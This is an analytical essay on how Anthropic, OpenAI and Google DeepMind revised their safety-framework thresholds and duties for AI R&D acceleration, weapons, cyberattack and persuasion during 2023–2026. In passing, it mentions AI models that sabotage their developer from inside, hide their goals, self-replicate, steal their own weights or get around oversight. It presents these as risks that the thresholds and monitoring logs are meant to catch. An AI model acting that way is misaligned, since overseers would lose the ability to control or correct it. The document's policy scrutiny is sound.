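| 27-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | No | Yes | Not met |

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown with other causes, there can be a strong argument that progress will stay steady.

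This is a fairly good reason based on danger, but it depends on the slowdown continuing. If the shortage of chips or ideas behind the slowdown eased, AI's contribution would suddenly lead to much faster progress. A company in this position would also be getting half its progress from AI, and might already be losing track of how its own research works. In the third row, AI has tripled the pace of progress, but the threshold still hasn't been crossed.

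Anthropic's revision looks better when compared with the older versions. From 2024 until March 2026, the policy measured progress against a fixed historical average, so AI that merely restored the old pace would not have crossed the threshold then either. Only the April wording arguably covered this case, and it did so for three months. But the current version keeps the April comparison and adds a tougher historical one, rather than returning to the historical comparison alone. Progress now has to clear whichever bar is higher. The bar rises if progress without AI speeds up, but stays at the old record if it slows down.

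The company made one more edit to the same sentence. The April version required only that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", while the July version requires that this seem likely. A 30% chance of further acceleration would satisfy the first wording but not the second. In the changelog, the company explains the decision about slowing progress but does not single out this change.

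Anthropic's models were close to the threshold when version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the models it had on 15 July. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the 9-fold example, that would be a 76-fold gain, compared with a threshold of 81-fold.

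METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The 2025 rule-out standard would have required Anthropic to show that the models were far enough below the threshold, which would have been very hard with an estimate of 1.97 out of 2. A plausible crossing triggers nothing under the current standard until Anthropic decides that the models have crossed the threshold.

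### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic announced that decision in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must give US regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner traces how the company changed its warnings to investors. In the original filing, on 26 October, Anthropic cautioned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own work until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, judging by how fast its work was advancing overall and by the models it expected to build.

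Anthropic had not based this on what it had observed from current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and wrote that it did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. This assessment of one model is compatible with the filing, which concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

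Anthropic's policy already allowed it to count expected progress before July. Version 3.1, from April, used the words "observe or expect", and the 2024 and 2025 versions used "observed or projected". There is a good case for including forecasts, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished. A company that waited for observed results would always apply its safeguards late.

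The drawback is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. METR published the assessment on 5 November, before the determination, so nobody outside Anthropic has publicly endorsed the forecast that the determination is based on.

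News coverage could easily mislead readers about what had happened. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The test in the policy instead compares the pace with what it would be without significant AI help and with the fastest earlier pace, and it also depends on whether AI was a major cause. The first amendment also contained the company's quarterly results, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentioned the new AI safety text but led with the loss. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

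The announcement does not look like an attempt to avoid the threshold. The public evidence did not force Anthropic to declare a crossing, and it could have kept saying that no current model had crossed. But declaring one also had fewer downsides for the company than it would have had a year earlier, and it may have appealed to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan. If he is right, Anthropic was telling investors that the plan was working.

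The duties that follow are mostly plans that Anthropic had already begun to carry out. Under version 3.4, the company will:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, which it had launched by April;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- regularly assess how its models tend to behave, partly by examining their inner workings;
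- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them;
- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with outside review.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October, five weeks before the determination, the company met its goal of outdoing its bug bounties. It tested this on its safeguards against biological weapons. The logging plan addresses a danger Anthropic described in the filing, that people may lose sight of processes that become too difficult to understand and control.

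Some stricter duties apply only to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. If a heavily redacted Risk Report covers such a model, an outside reviewer must see the full version and publish comments. If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The determination that Anthropic has met the threshold as a company is based on future models. Anthropic has not named a model that crosses it, so the duty of outside review may not apply yet. The duty to delay could apply earlier because it also covers imminent models, but few companies will ever have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

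Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Version 3.4 of the policy was still in force on 12 November. The policy calls for a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next one is due by February 2027.

### The seven questions applied

The seven questions for judging a revision give different results for the five changes. The answers are judgements based on what Anthropic published.

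| Question | 2.0: replication demoted | 2.1: levels split | 3.0: level 4 removed | 3.1: pace redefined | 3.4: second comparison added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence new? | None cited | Not needed | Partly | Yes, readers' questions | New argument, no new data |
| Is it independent of the current model? | Unclear | Probably | No | Unclear | Doubtful |
| Does it bear on the threat? | Yes | Yes | Mostly not | Partly | Yes |
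| Would it justify a tightening too? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Does the duty survive? | In a weaker form | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Did the reason come first? | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Does the old line still bind the current model? | No | Not needed | Partly | No | No |

The removal of level 4 is the hardest change to defend as principled revision. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was evidence about its tests, and it arose with the models that were approaching it, so it was, if anything, a reason to be more careful. To its credit, the company disclosed the difficulty before the rewrite, first with Opus 4.5 and again with Opus 4.6, but it had not said that it might respond by dropping the level.

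The July revision is harder to judge. Anthropic gave a specific reason related to the threat and left the duties unchanged, but it applied that reason unevenly. If the threshold is about progress taking off, the comparison with the fastest earlier pace would be enough, and a doubling of that pace should count even when more chips explain part of it. By keeping both comparisons, Anthropic made the threshold harder to cross whenever the two give different results. It also made the change a week before the date at which METR would find a crossing plausible. A sceptic will say that Anthropic adjusted the threshold as its models reached it. Anthropic could answer that nobody had to think hard about slowing progress until a crossing was near, which is why honest revisions also tend to come late.

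Anthropic published its reason for the change together with the new text, so outsiders had no chance to debate it beforehand. In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic had promised to update the public policy before any change took effect. Version 3.4 only requires it to publish "prior to or on" the effective date.

Anthropic would have helped readers most by reporting the July result under both wordings. The April wording required only a comparison with the pace expected without AI, and that comparison would have shown whether the revision kept the July models below the threshold. If it did, the revision gave Anthropic about four more months before the threshold was met, from 8 July to 10 November, when the company declared that it had met the harder version as well.

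## Rewritten thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and persuasion

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also rewritten their thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and persuasion. A rewrite spared the company requirements only if one of its models met the old threshold but not the new one.

The table lists the main changes between OpenAI's frameworks of December 2023 and April 2025, and between the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, and the April 2026 version.

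| Threshold | Old text | New text | Stated reason | Direction | Where models stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, persuasion, High | As persuasive as "a country-wide change agent" | None | Does not fit the new criteria for severe harm | Looser | Released models had to be at medium or below |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Helps experts make a new threat, or people with basic training make any threat | Helps people with basic training make a known threat | To tie each level to a specific risk | Looser | Not yet able to pose severe risks, but close |
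| OpenAI, cyberattack, Critical | Finds working exploits "across all software projects" | Finds them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | As above | Tighter | No model at Critical |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Replicates in the wild, steals itself, or does AI research alone | Superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace | Runaway AI research is a distinct risk | Looser | No model at Critical |
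| Anthropic, novel weapons, February 2026 | Substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes | Significantly helps threat actors do damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | Part of a complete rewrite | Mixed | Below the line, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, May 2026 | As in February | Can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, for damage comparable to COVID-19 | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Mixed, mostly looser | Summer models gave significant help but were below the new line |
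| Google DeepMind, AI research | Could greatly speed up research, for example by tripling algorithmic progress | Has already made AI progress substantially faster | To pick out the most critical threats | Looser | The framework gives no results |
| Google DeepMind, weapons, tracked level | None | Creates a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe harm" | To catch risks below the critical level | Tighter | The framework gives no results |

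### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI rewrote its framework when it thought its models were close to crossing a threshold. It reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could.

Cutting the four risk levels to two did little by itself to loosen OpenAI's framework. The 2023 version graded each risk low, medium, high or critical, and allowed a release only if the model scored medium or below with its safeguards on. Only the boundary between medium and high could therefore stop a release, and the new framework still has a High level. OpenAI dropped the lower two levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. But outsiders lost an early warning, because a medium rating in biology had meant that a model was already helping experts make known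 weapons, well before it could do the same for beginners.

Removing persuasion was a bigger step. On the 2023 scale, a model rated medium was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and one rated critical could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. OpenAI then called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) moved the risk to other policies, including the company's limits on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. It argued that persuasion did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

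OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same document in which it removed persuasion, so readers cannot tell whether persuasion failed to meet sensible criteria or whether the company wrote the criteria to exclude it. A stolen election might cause few of the deaths, injuries or financial losses that OpenAI counts as severe harm, but that could be a flaw in the definition as easily as a reason to remove persuasion.

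OpenAI's reasoning has some outside support. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that harm from manipulation would unfold slowly and that society could defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that a harm strike at once or be impossible to remedy rests on much the same idea. But Google DeepMind concluded only that very costly security was unnecessary, and it kept a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI's argument is reasonable, but it didn't require dropping the category.

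OpenAI's old rule blocked the release of any model above the High threshold for persuasion, so no model released under it can officially have been above that threshold. Since April 2025, the framework has had no persuasion threshold and has not required OpenAI to rate a new model's persuasiveness, so it provides no way to tell whether a later model became as effective as a national campaigner.

The persuasion category had also included tests for deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. Both are now among OpenAI's new "Research Categories", where the company studies a risk but has not set a level at which duties begin. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons there. It cited the difficulty of getting fissile material, which affects the danger itself, and the fact that much of the knowledge is classified, which limits only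 OpenAI's ability to test for it.

OpenAI removed two ways of crossing a threshold in biology. A model that helped an expert develop a new but weak threat used to count as High, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of greater danger. Expert help now counts only if the new threat is highly dangerous, in which case the model is rated Critical. A model that let anyone, even someone with no training, make a known weapon used to be rated Critical, and OpenAI would stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the score. Under the new text, the same model would probably be rated only High, and development could continue.

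By contrast, OpenAI lowered its cyberattack thresholds. Read literally, the first half of the old Critical definition required a model to succeed against "all software projects", whereas the new wording refers to "many" critical systems. A model that could break into 40 of 50 well-defended hospital and power-grid systems without human help would fall short of the old wording but probably satisfy the new. OpenAI also lowered the High threshold, from attacks on "hardened" targets to attacks on "reasonably hardened" ones.

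This tightening had little practical effect in April 2025, when OpenAI had no model at Critical in any category. It mattered more by 2026, when the company could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI would have found it easier to rule out exploits in all software, as the old text put it. But the other half of the definition, about devising and carrying out new kinds of attack, hardly changed, so Astra might have raised the same doubt under the old text.

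OpenAI loosened the last category most. In 2023, a model reached Critical if it could find and confirm, on its own, a single improvement that doubled the efficiency of computing. The new text requires either a superhuman AI researcher or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a model generation's worth of improvement in four weeks, which would have taken about 20 weeks in 2024. If AI normally improves 9-fold in a year, it would improve about 1.7-fold in three months at the normal pace and about 16-fold at five times that pace. A model that met the 2023 threshold by finding one doubling would fall well short of the new one.

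### From helping a weapons team to replacing its specialist

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It treats its newest models as having crossed the lower one, which covers help for people with basic technical training. The higher one covers novel weapons, and Anthropic rewrote it twice in 2026.

In March 2025 the higher threshold covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. The February 2026 version widened this to other threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. But Anthropic also required that the weapons be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, and left out nuclear and radiological weapons.

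Since May 2026, a model has had to do the job of a scarce expert to meet Anthropic's weapons threshold. In the wording Anthropic still used in July, a well-resourced team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. It measures the model's effect against a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon need only cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

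Two hypothetical AI models show how the May threshold is looser than the February one in some cases and stricter in others. The first model speeds up every stage of the work and triples a team's chance of success, from 2% to 6%, but the team still needs its specialist. If the weapon could be far worse than COVID-19, this model crosses the February threshold but not the May one. The second model replaces the specialist, but the resulting weapon could do only about as much damage as COVID-19, so the model crosses only the May threshold.

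Anthropic's real models look more like the first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. In the safety document published with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

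That is very close to the February wording, "significantly help threat actors". The scale of the damage remains an open question. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August estimates concern weapons much worse than COVID-19, which suggests that Anthropic is describing help with weapons of that kind. The Next Web mentions no separate verdict on this point. Mythos 5 was probably over the February threshold, or very near it, but only a ruling from Anthropic on the old wording could settle the matter.

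There is a fair argument for the new wording. Almost any good research tool helps a team of PhDs to some extent, so a threshold based on "help" is hard to apply. If the need for specialists is the main barrier, far more groups could make such a weapon once a model can replace them. Lowering the level of damage also makes sense. Anthropic calculated in August that even a 1% yearly chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so there is little reason to wait for something far worse.

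Anthropic's own risk estimates, however, suggest that a model can raise the risk without replacing anyone. As Mowshowitz reports them, the company put the chance that a given threat actor tries to develop such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give a risk per threat actor of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. A model that triples the chance of success triples that risk. Mowshowitz considers some of these figures much too low, and asks whether the chance of success might itself depend on how much the AI helps.

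Mowshowitz accepts that a model replacing a specialist is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. Doing so most obviously leaves out state programmes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive weapons programmes. The March 2025 threshold was written for programmes that already employ the right specialists and could use a model to work faster without replacing any of them.

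The new threshold also depends on the judgement of very few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* covers a later model that Anthropic again placed below the threshold. Anthropic based that decision mostly on the model's failure to show expert-level ideas and strategic judgement when people tested it. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

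Anthropic seems to have saved little work by keeping its models below the threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company introduced protective measures against novel weapons anyway. Its plan for models that cross the threshold mostly extends existing protections to more uses and adds advice for policymakers.

Crossing a threshold could still have embarrassed Anthropic, because it would probably have had to admit that it fell short of its own advice. Anthropic has to discuss in its Risk Reports whether its models have crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards match what it recommends for the whole industry. For novel weapons it recommends much stronger protection against theft, but Mowshowitz notes that its models are still secured to the older standard.

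The distinction between what a model can do and what its safeguards allow also mattered in practice. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Mowshowitz expects an AI company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they could never risk writing strict ones. But he wants them to require much better evidence for loosening a rule when a decision is pending,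 and to tolerate some real disadvantages from rules they have come to think are wrong. Anthropic's one-line reason for the May revision would not meet that standard.

### Google DeepMind's shorter list

Google DeepMind (2024) set seven critical levels in its first framework, across four areas: autonomy, biology, cyberattack and AI research. The current version has five critical levels and two lower ones. The company has widened the range of risks in some respects, adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to biological ones. Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, and the company added a level for harmful manipulation later that year.

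Two of the original levels have no direct successor. The first was for a model that could rent computers and keep copies of itself running. Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped treating self-replication, one of the field's earliest warning signs, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The second was for a model that could significantly help someone with a PhD develop novel biological threats. The current weapons level covers "low to medium resourced actors", which would include an expert working on a small budget but not a well-funded laboratory. In its current framework, Google DeepMind describes only the newest changes and gives no reason for dropping either level.

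All three companies therefore give less weight to help for experts than they once did. One defense is that experts are few and often already capable of harm, while a model that helps beginners adds far more potential attackers. Google DeepMind itself gave the counterargument in 2024, when it said that a very small number of biological agents could do exceptional harm and that discovering more of them would make a very severe attack or accident more likely. Similar changes by three rivals are some evidence that the original thresholds were badly placed, but they also suit any company whose models are becoming good at science.

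The cyberattack thresholds became harder to check from outside. In 2024, a model crossed one of them if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, which an outside tester could check by setting up a poorly defended network. The 2026 threshold requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the framework's glossary gives no number for "severe". A model that automated thousands of small break-ins would clearly have crossed the old threshold, but whether it crosses the new one depends on how Google DeepMind adds up the damage. Readers therefore can't tell from the text alone whether any Gemini model is above one threshold and below the other.

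For AI research, Google DeepMind moved its two levels in opposite directions. The 2024 text covered a model that "could" greatly accelerate research if widely used. The current text applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up as a result. Google DeepMind could previously have declared the threshold crossed based on test results, but now it must wait until the acceleration has happened. Anthropic, by contrast, counts acceleration it expects.

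The company tightened the other level, for full automation. A model once had to automate AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs", and now it needs only to do the work of any Google research team at about the same cost. A model that matched the researchers in ability and cost would meet only the new threshold. "Any team" could also mean that one team is enough, which would make the threshold lower still.

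In September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that needed the most rigorous treatment. That left a gap below the critical levels, and seven months later the company introduced "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe, including one for weapons. At these levels, the company must still judge the remaining risk acceptable before release, but it does not have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the danger is under control. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes a similar tier for biology, triggered when a model removes some of the obstacles to making a weapon.

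The tracked levels look like a genuine tightening of the framework. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes them as a real improvement but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. It also notes that v3.1 was the only version published without a press release.

The second tracked level concerns models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a rule-out standard, unlike the one for faster AI research, so it treats doubt more strictly.

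## Changes to what a crossed threshold requires

A developer can leave a threshold unchanged but reduce its own obligations once a model crosses it. Heron's developer did this when it replaced four months of outside testing with safeguards that it judged "appropriate". Anthropic narrowed one of its duties in May 2025 and dropped a much larger one in February 2026. OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival behaves badly, which goes further than Anthropic's first change but not as far as its second.

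### A security standard narrowed eight days before use

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could help people with basic training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon needed a set of protections called ASL-3. These covered both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

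In October 2024, Anthropic promised that its ASL-3 security would counter "most insider risk", except from highly sophisticated employees whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, it promised to counter only "basic" insider risk. Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic announced the first use of ASL-3, for its model Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

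The new exception is wider than it sounds because Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. An engineer who copies the weights during a normal working day would count as sophisticated. The standard therefore no longer had to stop the people best placed to steal a model. However, the 2024 text had already excluded state programmes that targeted Anthropic by compromising its staff, so the main addition was employees with access who steal for their own reasons.

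Anthropic justified the change using its threat model. For weapons, it worried about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the filters) than from theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, it thought they added little to the risk. For AI research, it worried about models sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

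This is a reason about danger, and I'd expect many security experts to accept the part about jailbreaks.

 

Anthropic considered how many people could steal the model's weights, but not how many could obtain copies afterward, which weakens its argument. A single employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, but it cannot recall published weights. It could have argued that an insider who steals for money would keep the weights private, but it did not do so in its changelog.

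The timing mattered because, if Anthropic had missed the standard, the policy would have required it to find temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance or, if it could not, delete the weights. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but under its rules that doubt was enough to trigger the duty. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy whether Anthropic's security on 22 May would have met the older wording. If it would have, the exclusion made no practical difference to that release.

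Fifty-two days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training any ASL-3 model. It announced this change in the changelog for version 2.1, so *Silent Revision* is not needed to find it. Arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds at every upgrade. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company activated ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, and reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The criticism is fair for the safeguards, which Anthropic still planned to describe "in a future update", but less fair for the abilities, because version 2.1 described two that were expected to require ASL-4.

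Anthropic brought back protection against insiders in 2026, but as a recommendation for the industry. It says that once AI can dramatically speed up research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious staff with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan relies on its central logs.

### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

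OpenAI's clause applies when another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then loosen its requirements for its own model, even though the model is still above the threshold. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

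The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want to misuse OpenAI's model, and its filters stop 95 of them. If all 95 would switch to a rival model without safeguards, the filters prevent no harm. But if 30 would not switch, because the rival's model is weaker or unavailable to them, the filters still stop those 30. Applying the clause well therefore depends on estimating how many people would not switch, and OpenAI makes that estimate itself.

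The requirement to stay ahead of the rival limits how far standards can fall. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could in principle go down to 41%, provided it judged the extra risk small. The rival could not use a similar clause to go lower, because OpenAI would still be more careful. The clause therefore prevents developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it lets the others drop to just above the level of the least careful one.

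### How Anthropic's exception grew

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, removed the commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready and reclassified the stronger future safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It also redefined the AI research threshold. Williams and Freund are less worried about the lost pause than some other critics, partly because they believe an escape clause had always made it conditional, a claim that the older versions only partly support.

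| Version | What happens if safeguards are not ready | When Anthropic may proceed anyway | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pauses | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help in defence | Consult governments and make its case publicly where possible |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to February 2026 | Anthropic uses equivalent temporary measures, or restricts the model and pauses training of similar ones | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act |
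| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic may continue, except in two situations | No exception is needed | Explain its reasoning in a Risk Report |

In 2023, Anthropic had a rogue state in mind when it described the emergency that could lead it to reconsider its commitment. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met the conditions, and the company rejected the idea that a rival's dangerous model could excuse its own. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. For the first 13 months, then, the commitment was conditional only in that Anthropic would reconsider it in an emergency close to war.

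The second version reversed the principle. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's reason, in wording it still used in 2025, was that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. This exception was looser than OpenAI's because it also covered a rival that was only on track to pass a threshold soon, and because it did not require Anthropic to stay more careful than the rival.

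Few readers would have noticed the exception, because Anthropic put it in a footnote about policy changes and left it out of the changelog's list of notable changes for version 2.0. In the same changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The opening sentence of version 2.2 describes the policy as a public commitment of that kind, without mentioning rivals. So the claim that the commitment was always conditional is accurate from October 2024, but Anthropic did a poor job of telling people about the condition.

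Anthropic explicitly committed to pausing in 2023, when it wrote "we commit to pause". In 2025 it still wrote that it "will pause training" if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security Anthropic did not yet have. For the levels above ASL-3, which it had barely defined, a pause was only implied by the general commitment.

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. In the second case, it must match their level of safety. Neither duty applies if a careless rival is close behind, or if Anthropic lacks good evidence about what its rivals are doing. This reverses the earlier default, since the old exception let Anthropic loosen its safeguards only after it found that a rival was careless.

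In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This describes the company's intentions but doesn't give readers a condition they could check.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Williams and Freund agree that this is a real problem.

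Whether a lone pause by Anthropic makes things worse depends on how much of its use moves to less protected models. Suppose a given amount of use creates 10 units of risk on a rival's poorly protected model and 4 on Anthropic's. A pause then reduces the total risk only if less than 40% of Anthropic's use moves to the rival. But the old policy called for a pause only when Anthropic's safeguards fell short of what it thought necessary. If those weaker safeguards raised the risk from its own model to 8, a pause would reduce the total if less than 80% of the use moved. These invented numbers leave out the research Anthropic would lose, which counts against a pause, and the effect on governments, which might count in favour.

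Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and could have led others to act. Anthropic doubts it could make the warning convincing. It uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for unclear results like those from its biology tests. A company that paused in that zone would be asking governments to act on evidence that the company itself found inconclusive. This is a good argument against expecting too much from a pause, but a weaker one for removing the pause altogether, because the old rules deliberately treated doubt as a reason for caution.

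Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has said that sufficient regulation isn't looking likely. They reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it than it has. Anthropic blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and growth, and still lists policy work among its goals.

The second argument for the change is that the old duties gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a crossing. Its November 2026 determination, made when no automatic pause was at stake, partly fits this account, though the company also had investors to consider.

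Taken to its conclusion, this argument would count against attaching any serious duty to a threshold, since every such duty gives the developer a reason to stay below it. Another remedy is to let someone else make the decision. Version 3.0 moves only a little in that direction, requiring outside review only of heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Williams and Freund write that in the meantime the company will be "grading its own homework".

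A company that proceeds because its rivals are just as dangerous will be tempted to describe its own contribution to the risk as small. To counter this, the new policy commits Anthropic to admitting when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make the added risk look minor. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy, must both approve the report if the comparison with rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The earlier footnote had no such procedure for individual decisions.

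A third argument is that Anthropic should not keep a promise on paper that it would break in practice. Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. Anthropic chose the third option, which Williams and Freund prefer.

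They may be right, but Anthropic made the promise sound harder to keep than it was. Its example of an impossible requirement was SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The standard it moved into the recommendations roughly corresponds to SL4, although Anthropic had warned that the most advanced models might need more. In May 2025, it had also written that the safeguards in its policy were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". More importantly, a company that can't build a safeguard can still pause. The commitment was expensive, and Anthropic had foreseen this in 2023, when it promised to plan its finances around it.

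A promise can also do some good even if the company might break it. Williams and Freund point out that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that disclosing high risk in a report will not draw the same reaction. A fourth option would have been to publish the new plan but keep the old commitment in force until a rival met the conditions in the footnote. But staff would then have had to work towards two plans, one of which the company no longer believed in.

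Loss of trust is the hardest harm to assess. Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as abandoning a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky answers that making specific commitments of this kind was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. Mowshowitz adds that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made them. Williams and Freund put some of the blame on Anthropic for letting people believe the pause was binding, but they think it can rebuild trust by following the new policy.

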